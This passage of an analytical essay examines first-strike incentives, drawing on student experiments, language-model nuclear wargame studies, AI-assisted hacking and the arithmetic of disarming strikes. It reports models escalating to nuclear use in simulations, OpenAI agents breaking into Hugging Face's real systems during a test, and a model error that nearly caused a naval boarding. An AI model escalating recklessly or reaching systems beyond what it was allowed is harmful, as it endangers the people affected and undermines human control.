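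Governments usually decide in groups. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, tested whether this matters with 399 students, some playing alone and some in groups of three that shared a button and had five minutes to talk. Each person started with 500 yen. An attack cost the attackers 100 yen each and the victims 400 each. Because people tend to think groups more aggressive than individuals, the researchers expected more attacks on groups. Their test statistics imply these rates, with 50 parties in each row:

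| Attacking party | Opponent | Share that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Individual | 42% |
| Individual | Group of three | 34% |
| Group of three | Group of three | 44% |
| Group of three | Individual | 72% |

Contrary to the prediction, groups facing a lone opponent attacked far more than anyone else. Mifune and colleagues suggest that these groups had more to lose, since an attack would cost a group 1,200 yen in total but a lone player only 400. The groups may also have assumed that an outnumbered person would be frightened enough to strike.

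If so, they were mistaken, because lone players facing a group attacked least. With these payoffs, attacking is the better choice only if the chance of being attacked is above 40 per cent. The groups faced a 34 per cent chance and would have done slightly better on average by waiting. Most of the lone players did not attack, although they faced a 72 per cent chance of being attacked. When two groups met, the closest case to two governments, five minutes of discussion made no measurable difference.

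The next table compares the experiments. The break-even column shows the chance of being attacked above which a player does better by pushing, again assuming that the players are equally fast.

| Experiment | Both hold back | Attacker | Victim | Break-even | Share that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, first study | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | Almost 50% |
| 2013, second study | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | 30% |
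| 2016, individuals | 500 | 400 | 100 | 40% | 42% |
| 2017 | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 33% | 19% |

Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi think attacks were rarer in 2017 because victims lost half of their starting money, compared with two-thirds in 2013. That is plausible, but the two 2013 studies used the same stakes and their attack rates still differed by about 20 percentage points. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to vary the damage within one experiment. The students who attacked in 2017 were more fearful than the danger warranted, because at the actual rate of attack, attacking was worth about 861 yen on average and holding back about 904.

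### War against a rival that cannot attack

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied the opposite case, in which the opponent can never attack but will soon be stronger. In each of two stages, a rising player offers a declining player a split of 10 tokens, and the declining player either accepts or fights. A war ends the game and costs each side 5 tokens, and the winner takes all 20 tokens from the two stages.

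The declining player would win 80 per cent of wars in the first stage but only 30 per cent in the second. Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens, and fighting later is worth 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1. The rising player can offer at most 10 tokens in the first stage, one fewer than the declining player would get by fighting at once. A declining player who accepts a generous first offer cannot demand more in the second stage. Both would prefer a deal that gave the declining player 12 tokens over the two stages, but the rising player would have no reason to honour it. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe.

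The 470 participants were students at Nanjing Audit University in China, who played 20 rounds in one of seven versions of the game.

| Version | Value of fighting at once | Theory predicts | Early wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | War | 57% |
| Smaller shift in power (70% to 30%) | 9 | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | 11 | Peace | 44% |
| Two minutes of free chat before each round | 11 | War | 29% |
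| Same opponent in all 20 rounds | 11 | War | 37% |
| War costs each side 9 | 7 | Peace | 27% |
| War costs each side 1 | 15 | War | 72% |

War was more common when the shift in power was larger, when war was cheaper and when promises were not binding, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts war every time in some versions of the game and never in others, and the students' choices were far from that pattern. In the basic game, many accepted a guaranteed 10 tokens instead of a gamble worth 11 on average, perhaps because they disliked risk or thought an equal split was fair.

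Binding promises helped less than they could have because the rising players often promised too little. In 42 per cent of cases they promised fewer than the 11 tokens needed, and about 60 per cent of those offers led to war, compared with 32 per cent of the offers that were large enough.

The effect of chat is more surprising, since a rising player could break any promise made in it. In the basic game, rising players also announced their planned second-stage offers, and declining players ignored these announcements. Free conversation, however, halved the number of wars. It seems to have helped pairs settle on an equal division, either 10 tokens followed by none or 5 in each stage. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 66 per cent of the time without chat and 31 per cent with it.

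In the preemptive strike game, players almost stopped attacking when the opponent had no button to attack with. In the game about prevention, the opponent could never attack, but more than half of the encounters still ended in war. Disarming can therefore reassure a rival that fears an attack, but not one that fears the bargain it will have to accept later.

### Language models in nuclear crises

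In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play invented countries in a series of wargames. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. Newer models have long since replaced those used in both studies.

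In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games, totalling 329 turns, between two nuclear powers. On each turn, both models chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. They also announced what they intended to do, but they didn't have to follow through. Each nuclear move, including a threat, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme. The opponent saw the resulting move but wasn't told that it was an accident.

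Payne reports that 95 per cent of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for military targets. This figure is probably too high, because it counts every move at or above a certain level of severity, and two of those moves are only threats. One of them, a threat to destroy major cities, was often Claude's most severe move.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move and an accident turned it into a full attack. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. It cited that fear, writing that "the window for preemptive action is closing" and that its opponent was probably using repeated warnings to hide final preparations.

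This reasoning came from the scenario given to the models, in which the enemy might launch within hours, whoever struck first would probably survive, and failing to act meant "certain destruction". A player who believes this should attack, so Gemini's decision is weak evidence that it tends to imagine threats.

Claude responded differently to the same scenario in a game against Gemini. It pointed out that the intelligence had significant gaps and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Gemini then also de-escalated. Three turns later, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a first strike. It still went on to escalate gradually and win.

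GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a time limit. In a contest over mining rights, it was behind on the final turn and used a tactical nuclear weapon, reasoning that the alternative was certain defeat. This is closer to prevention than to preemption, because GPT-5.2 expected to lose under the game's rules if it waited, whether or not its opponent attacked.

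No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Payne suggests that training may have steered the models away from conceding, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring may be a simpler explanation. Whichever side made the more aggressive move gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a model playing to win had little reason to concede.

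### Fear and greed in simpler simulations

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a game much closer to Schelling's, in which two models repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. It covered 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. In the basic version, 65 per cent of games ended in war, and all but one of the wars began in the first period. The share rose to 81 per cent with three players and to 100 per cent when the players knew there would be exactly ten periods.

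The frequency of war varied widely between models. GPT-5 ended up at war in 96 per cent of its games across all versions, while Claude Sonnet had no wars in the basic version.

Chupilkin classified 28 per cent of the models' written explanations in the basic version as precautionary or preemptive. This is not the share of attacks that fear caused, because about 560 of the 666 explanations came from the 28 peaceful games. A peaceful game ran for ten periods and produced 20 explanations, while a game with an immediate attack produced only two. Chupilkin also warns that the explanations may not reveal how a model reached its choice.

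A further difficulty is that each player does best by attacking while the other does nothing, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma. Greed and fear are both reasons to attack, and both appear in a sentence GPT-5 wrote, that attacking avoided the worst result and might bring the best. The students in the preemptive strike game had nothing to gain by attacking, and some of them faced an opponent without a button. Neither Chupilkin nor Payne included a comparison with a harmless opponent, so we cannot tell from their results how much less aggressive the models would be against one.

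When the models could send each other messages, the share of games ending in war fell to 43 per cent. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" before attacking, a warning that would have removed the danger of surprise. But the models could not read a message until the period after it was sent, and nearly all the wars that messaging prevented would have begun in the first period. The models must have been responding to the prospect of talking, or to the different wording of the prompt, before they had read any reassurance.

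### One question, several answers

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger study. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, changed details such as the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent.

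These figures are far lower than Payne's partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of such games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from Payne's inclusion of threats, the scoring, and opponents who escalated in return.

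Jensen and colleagues also tested something close to fear by adding a sentence saying that the country's survival was at stake, followed by one that raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, and did not change significantly for the other five models. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the increase may reflect the suggestion of a strike as much as the danger. Which country the models advised made a larger difference. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States.

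Even the language of the question can change what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave models the same history of nine rounds of rising tension between two invented countries and asked them to decide only the tenth. Some recommended a nuclear launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A rate of escalation measured with one prompt is therefore not a stable property of a model.

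### From laboratories to governments

The experiments with people are good evidence about causes because the researchers changed only one condition. They show that some people with nothing to gain will attack out of fear, and that others will attack a harmless opponent because it is about to become stronger. They are poor evidence about how often governments would attack for either reason. If two groups of students can differ by 20 percentage points under the same rules, there is little reason to expect a cabinet to match either group.

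The small stakes probably made attacking more attractive to the players than it would be to a government. In the preemptive strike games, a mistaken attack cost a player between 7 and 20 per cent of their money, or about a dollar. In the original example of Arlen and Boria, the attacker lost 30 per cent of the value of peace, and a nuclear war could destroy almost everything a government cares about. When Abbink and colleagues raised the cost of war to 9 tokens, early wars had nearly disappeared by the later rounds. The students' behaviour may be a better guide to attacks that leaders believe will do their own side little harm.

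The strike games also leave out most of what happens in a crisis. The players could not talk to their opponents, ask an ally for help or wait for better information, and most of those who attacked did so within about a second. The 1967 crisis between Israel and Egypt lasted three weeks, and two superpowers urged restraint. But the players also never received a false warning. The games therefore test fear that comes from guessing what a stranger will do, and cannot test Schelling's second model, in which the danger comes from unreliable warning systems.

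Language models are a poor substitute for political leaders, but their behaviour matters if officials rely on their advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence the reports and options those humans see, as one did in 2026 when its error about a Chinese ship's cargo nearly led to a boarding. For 24 per cent of the escalation questions in the study by Jensen and colleagues, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others, so an official who asked only once could not tell that the advice varied.

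## Does AI-assisted hacking reward the side that attacks first?

Unlike a missile, a hacking tool can stop working overnight, because it depends on a flaw in the target's software or on hidden access to its network. A defender who receives a warning can often remove either with a simple change, and even a routine update may close the flaw by accident. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that this puts attackers under pressure to use their tools while they still can. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, compare such tools to secret torpedoes that could run in the shallow water of Pearl Harbor. A government that thinks war is inevitable may see no point in waiting for the enemy to discover its secret advantage.

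The risk of losing a tool is a weak reason for war if peace would be just as good without the tool. Arlen, the invented state with hidden access to Boria's military networks, values peace at 100 and striking first at 70, so it would rather let the access expire than use it. The risk matters more if Arlen also fears that Boria may attack next month. Being attacked is worth 50 to Arlen if it still has its access, because it can then hit back at once, and 30 if it has lost the access. If the access has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the month, Arlen does better to strike now only if it puts the chance of Boria attacking above 58 per cent. If the access has a 10 per cent chance of lasting, that threshold falls to 44 per cent.

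A crisis can make war more likely while also shortening the time an attacker's access lasts. Boria, worried about an attack, searches its networks, changes its passwords and disconnects old machines. These steps are defensive, but they give Arlen a reason to use its access before losing it. Healey and Jervis quote a report co-written by James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, which describes this danger and predicts that both sides will have strong incentives to use cyber weapons heavily at the start of a major war.

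### When hacking calms a crisis and when it inflames one

Healey and Jervis argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on how close the two sides already are to war. They describe four mechanisms:

- Pressure release: when both sides want to avoid war, hacking lets leaders respond to a provocation without killing anyone.
- Spark: hacking becomes so damaging that it causes a crisis.
- Pull out the big guns: frequent crises over other matters tempt states to hack more aggressively, and the victims become less willing to tolerate it.
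- Escalation inversion: when war seems likely, each side wants to use its cyber weapons early, and this speeds up the move to war.

Healey and Jervis's example of pressure release comes from June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed an attack on Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond with violence. When they wrote, no state had answered another state's cyberattack with armed force.

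Other research supports the calming effect. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that war games, statistical studies, surveys and case studies have found little evidence that cyber operations cause escalation. Healey and Jervis accept these findings but point out that states learned to hack each other in the decades after the Cold War, when the major powers were mostly avoiding armed conflict. The period, rather than anything special about hacking, may explain their restraint.

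In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a bombing that did the same damage. This suggests that a cyberattack is less likely to start a war, but Healey and Jervis worry that an enemy who knows about this reluctance will be more tempted to try a surprise cyberattack.

They also ask whether each side's reactions to the other tend to shrink or grow, the test Schelling applied to warning systems, and tentatively conclude that they grow. The main American military cyber command had about 25 people in 1998, over 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, and rivals built commands of their own. This is good evidence of an arms race, but weak evidence of how a government would behave in the last days before a war. Since 2018, the US military has followed a strategy of constantly disrupting its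 rivals' hackers, partly in the hope that each side will learn the other's limits. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, think this may hurt rivals but is unlikely to produce lasting stability.

The escalation inversion is still a forecast, because no two major cyber powers have come close enough to war to test it. Healey and Jervis suggest that cyber weapons may play the role in a third world war that mobilisation timetables played in the first. This is a more modest claim than it sounds, because the timetables explain the haste of July 1914 better than they explain the decision for war. Their stronger argument is that leaders may act on the belief that surprise cyberattacks work, whether or not it is true.

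### What a cyber strike would have to achieve

Striking first may bring little gain even if hacking favours the offence. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) treats these as separate questions. To create a large first-strike advantage, a cyber strike would have to reliably weaken the victim's response for long enough that the attacker could exploit it.

Hacking most targets does little to weaken the victim's ability to retaliate. If Arlen blacks out Boria's cities, Boria's hackers can still black out Arlen's, since many damaging attacks require no more than a laptop. Lohn adds that a state can rebuild its hacking tools much faster than it can replace a submarine. Two states with badly defended power grids could therefore do each other great harm no matter which attacked first. The victim also keeps its aircraft and missiles. The strategist Lawrence Freedman,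 whom Healey and Jervis quote, asks how a first blow in cyberspace would "turn into a lasting political gain", since hackers cannot occupy territory.

Networks are also so complicated that an attack may fail, do far more damage than planned, or spread to the wrong victims. Suppose that a strike by Arlen or Boria works only half the time, and that a failed strike leads to a war on even terms, worth 50 to each. Striking first is then worth 60 instead of 70, and being struck first is worth 40 instead of 30. The first-strike advantage falls from 40 to 20, and striking becomes Arlen's better choice only if it is at least 67 per cent sure that Boria will attack, up from 43 per cent.

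AI could make attacks more reliable by allowing more of them. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. But if each attempt also has a 5 per cent chance of alerting the defender, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will do so. Attempts that all depend on the same flaw may also fail together.

The effects of cyberattacks have usually been temporary. A two-day blackout of Boria's radar helps Arlen only if Arlen's aircraft or troops are ready to use those two days. Russia cut power to parts of Ukraine twice before 2018, and Lohn describes hacking's role in Russia's later invasion as somewhat limited. Healey and Jervis reply that past attacks are a poor guide, because computers now control dams, pipelines and power grids, where an attack could do physical damage that takes much longer to repair.

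### Lohn's forecast for AI

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Lohn also took 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict, which Healey, Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog had gathered separately, and considered how better AI might change each argument and claim. This produced 44 possible effects but no overall verdict, and Lohn calls the individual judgements preliminary.

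AI could increase the pressure to attack early by helping defenders find and repair flaws sooner, so that an attacker's tools expire faster. It could also shorten the preparations for an attack, leaving the victim less time to notice them. But AI could also help an attacker find new flaws and build new tools whenever it needs them. Such an attacker would have less to lose by waiting and less need to plant hidden access in advance, which is provocative if the other side finds it during a crisis.

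The outcome therefore depends on how fast tools expire compared with how fast attackers can replace them. Suppose access to a certain network lasts 12 months on average and takes three months to regain. A state that keeps trying will have access 80 per cent of the time. If AI cuts both periods to a twelfth, access lasts a month and takes about a week to regain, so the state still has it 80 per cent of the time. If AI shortens only the life of the access, the figure drops to 25 per cent, and a state that has access today has a much stronger reason to use it.

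Lohn also argues that surprise would matter less if AI made attackers dominant. They could announce their targets in advance because defenders could not stop them, and the threat alone might force the victim to disconnect important services. The invented figures below show how the value of surprise can differ from the strength of the offence.

| | Chance of breaking in if the defender is unwarned | Chance if the defender is warned | Gain from surprise |
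|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers dominate | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Warning makes a large difference | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Defenders dominate | 10% | 2% | 8 points |

Surprise is most valuable in the middle row, where attackers are weaker than in the top row. The top row is still dangerous if a successful attack would leave the victim unable to strike back, because each side would then want to attack first even without surprise.

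Lohn finds it "far from clear" that AI will give attackers such a large tactical edge. Defenders design their own networks and can give their AI systems as much computing power and information as they like. An attacker's AI has to run on whatever computing power it can use unnoticed on the victim's machines, or exchange data with a distant server, which may also reveal it. Many steps in an attack, such as copying files, are already about as fast as the equipment allows, and defenders can slow others down by requiring human approval. But attackers' tools can fail often with little consequence, while defenders have to keep services running as they make repairs.

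### More effort on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe give a reason why better AI could help attackers at first and defenders later. Their model concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose that a system contains N flaws, that the attacker finds A of them at random and that the defender finds D. The share the defender has missed is (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect

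**A × (N − D)/N**

zero-days. The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Zero-days for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each find only a few software flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both mostly gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few remain that only the attacker could find. A better search tool has the same effect as more searching by both sides. If AI tools also tend to find the same flaws no matter who runs them, the defender benefits further.

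The model assumes that no new flaws appear and that finding a flaw is enough to remove it. In practice, organisations often take much longer to install a repair than developers took to write it. If defenders install repairs for only half of the flaws they find, an attacker who finds 50 flaws can still use about 38 of them, and one who finds 90 or all 100 can still use about 50. More searching by both sides then never helps the defence. AI that tests and installs repairs might therefore help defenders more than AI that finds flaws.

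If the defence does catch up, the period just before could be tense. A state that holds many zero-days and expects its rival to remove most of them within a year is in the same position as Arlen before Boria replaced its software. Its preventive motive to attack would be strongest if only the rival's defences were about to improve, since a state that expects its own networks to become safer too has less reason to fear waiting.

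### AI attackers and defenders in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed on it every time.

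GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In July, during another test, OpenAI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

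These results are strong evidence that AI can break into networks, but they do not measure a first-strike advantage. To measure one, testers would have to run the same attack against warned and unwarned defenders and compare the success rates. Nobody was watching in Zero Energy, so it corresponds at best to the unwarned case.

A lead in hacking AI may not last long. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Task length here means the time a human expert would need. AISI has also found that the lag between the best models and those anyone can download has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, although that comparison does not cover the large advances after February. A state with the best hacking AI may therefore expect rivals to catch up within months,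 which could tempt it to act while it is ahead. But it has less reason to hurry if it expects its own developers to keep improving their models at the same pace.

Defenders are also using AI on a large scale. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, the operating system most servers run on, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. But Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to help attackers more, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The same article reports that models from four American companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

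Until early November, experts had not seen attacks rise in step with the number of flaws developers were finding. On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers who rely on known weaknesses have little reason to hurry, because if one organisation changes its exposed password, another will soon expose one. A state that has spent years getting into one well-defended military network is under much more pressure to use its tools before they stop working. Neither the NCSC's reports nor AISI's tests show how well AI can break into such a network.

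### An intruder in a command network

Hacking the networks that carry military orders and warnings of attack could especially favor the side that strikes first, because a state that cannot see an attack or send orders may be unable to retaliate. Even a short failure could be enough if missiles arrive during it. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists cyberattacks on nuclear command systems among the ways AI might create more extreme first-strike advantages. But an attacker cannot rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and if the attack fails, the victim's forces may retaliate.

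Suppose Arlen finds Boria's software in Arlen's own warning network during a crisis. Boria may have put it there to spy, to prepare an attack or to keep both options open, and Lohn notes that an intruder may not have decided. Boria may also be watching the network for reassurance that Arlen is not about to attack. Arlen can remove the software, keep it under observation, switch to a backup, put its forces on alert or ask Boria for an explanation. Removing it is the obvious choice, but if Boria was relying on it for warning, Boria will suddenly lose that warning and may wonder what Arlen wants to hide. If Boria meant to use the software in a war, it will have lost a weapon and may hurry to use any others that Arlen has not found.

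Arlen also has to decide whether the discovery is a reason to strike. Suppose Arlen had put the chance of an imminent attack at 25 per cent. Boria would have planted such software 95 per cent of the time if it were about to attack, and 60 per cent of the time if it only wanted to spy. The discovery therefore raises Arlen's estimate only to 35 per cent, still below the 43 per cent at which it would strike.

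But Arlen has also learned that its warnings may fail, so absorbing an attack may now be worth only 10 instead of 30. This lowers the limit to 33 per cent, and Arlen does better to strike. Neither change alone would have been enough. If Arlen also doubts that its own orders would get through, a strike becomes less attractive. If a strike is worth 60 instead of 70, the limit rises to 44 per cent, and Arlen does better to wait and repair its network.

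AI could make such discoveries more common during a crisis, when they are most dangerous. A government that searches its networks with powerful AI tools may find an intruder's software that has been there for years and mistake it for new preparations for an attack. Lohn suggests that if the software is an AI agent, analysts could test a captured copy to see what would make it do damage. Such tests would help less in a crisis, because the agent's owners could send it new instructions at any time.

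Defensive AI adds another source of error. An agent that disconnects part of a command network in response to a suspected intrusion cuts off communication just as an enemy attack would, and officers would have little time to find out which had happened. An enemy might also trick the agent into doing this. Humans can make similar mistakes by following routine orders. For example, standard procedure led American ships to use depth charges against Soviet submarines that carried nuclear weapons during the Cuban missile crisis.

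If Arlen had a separate backup that could receive warnings and send orders without the infected network, absorbing an attack would again be worth 30, and an estimate of 35 per cent would no longer justify a strike. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, has proposed protecting a small part of the country's strategic forces against cyberattack in this way. Healey and Jervis think such protection need not be perfect, as long as an attacker has no realistic hope of disarming its victim.

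## Could AI make a disarming strike on nuclear forces possible?

A disarming strike is an attack that leaves an enemy unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hacking a command network could only be part of such a strike. Even if Arlen cut Boria's commanders off from their forces for a day, it would still have to destroy Boria's missiles before the network recovered.

Retaliation removes the reward for striking first, because the attacker loses its own cities anyway. Tan expresses this with a formula. Let π be the chance that a strike disarms the enemy, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attack itself. Striking is better than continued peace only if

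**πV > (1 − π)D + I.**

If I is negligible and π, the probability of success, is 50 per cent, success must be worth more than the damage from retaliation to justify a strike. If π is 10 per cent, success must be worth more than nine times that damage, and it is hard to think of anything worth nine times the loss of a country's largest cities.

To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to defeat all of these at almost the same moment:

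- Submarines, which hide at sea and may each carry as many as 200 warheads.
- Mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles from one hiding place to another.
- Silos, which stay in one place but survive anything except an almost direct hit.
- Command links, which carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces.
- Any missiles that the surviving forces launch, which the attacker's missile defence would have to stop.

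Bombers also make a disarming strike harder, since they can hide or stay in the air. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds that many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, firing when sensors detect an attack and before any warhead has landed. The attacker would have to either strike before they could launch or disrupt their warning systems.

### The arithmetic of survival

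Suppose Boria has 100 launchers and Arlen has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. The last column of the table applies Tan's formula, ignoring the cost of the attack and assuming that even one surviving launcher would do the full damage.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Value success must have, as a multiple of the damage from retaliation |
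|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | About 38,000 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 168 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 |

Better tracking barely raises the chance of a perfect strike until tracking is already very good, when a small improvement raises it a lot. Reaching 99 per cent is also hard, because Arlen has to find a launcher, keep track of it, reach it in time and destroy it. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, the chance of destroying that launcher is only 96 per cent, and the chance of destroying all 100 is below 2 per cent. Small arsenals are much more exposed. Against ten launchers, with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, Arlen would have a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all.

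Missile defence can make up for some misses. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead and Arlen's defences stop 80 per cent of them, a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher is as good as a 99 per cent chance without defences. But if a single submarine with 100 warheads survived, about 20 of them would still get through.

These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which would be false if the launchers shared a weakness. Suppose all of Boria's launchers need an order sent over the same command link, and Arlen has a 50 per cent chance of cutting that link for long enough to find and destroy the surviving launchers. The chance that Boria cannot retaliate rises from 0.6 per cent to about 50 per cent, even though Arlen's missiles have not improved.

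The attacker's attempts to find launchers may also share a weakness. Suppose Arlen relies on one AI system that has a 95 per cent chance of locating every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of being completely wrong. On average, five launchers still survive, but the actual number is either zero or 100. If Arlen can trust those figures, it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying every launcher, but it risks retaliation from Boria's entire arsenal if the system fails.

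### Tracking submarines and mobile launchers

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace went through these targets in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026. They think AI will make nuclear forces easier to find but is unlikely to give any government enough confidence to launch a disarming strike.

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellite radar that might pick up a wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine it detected. But the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, most of these drones can't operate for long, and a rival could sabotage sensors near its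 coast or broadcast recordings of submarines to create false targets.

The United States tracked Soviet submarines well for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s. They were noisier than American submarines and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy cites this as evidence that a defender can be slow to adapt, although the American advantage was never enough for a disarming strike. He also cites Tom Stefanick's judgement that missile submarines will probably remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least another 20 years.

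AI might shorten that period by speeding up research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than it does now. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at today's rate. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one's first patrol, sensing technology would already be 50 years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires.

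The tenfold increase is an assumption, and faster research would still have to find a signal strong enough to use. Better superconductors might help. These materials can make magnetic detectors extremely sensitive, but they currently have to be kept very cold. Pruet and colleagues report that AI has shown promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though no breakthrough had been confirmed when they wrote. Even with better superconductors, a hull's magnetic effect weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a detector 1,000 times more sensitive would have at best ten times the range.

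The imagined case is still worrying because a navy can put new sensors on drones within a few years, while a submarine has to serve for decades. AI would also speed up research on hiding submarines, but some of the results might not be usable on submarines already in service. Moving the submarines would be quicker than replacing them. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy navies couldn't reach them.

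AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, since satellites already collect more images than human analysts can study. Faster analysis also reduces the area an attacker must bombard, because the launcher has less time to move. Six minutes after its last sighting, a launcher driving at 50 kilometres per hour could be anywhere in an area of about 80 square kilometres. After an hour, that area grows to about 7,900 square kilometres.

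The defender has inexpensive countermeasures. If launchers drive twice as fast, the area they could be in becomes four times as large. Crews can move at night or under cloud, hide in tunnels, hang netting over roads and build decoys. With nine convincing decoys for every real launcher, Boria could make Arlen track 1,000 vehicles instead of 100. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that a state does not need advanced AI for most of these measures.

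### Command links and missile defence

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear deterrent, and the hardest to assess. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and aircraft. Some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where a nuclear weapon might not reach them.

Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed, which may be to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leadership was gone. These arrangements make a shared command link less of a weakness, because cutting it no longer disables every launcher.

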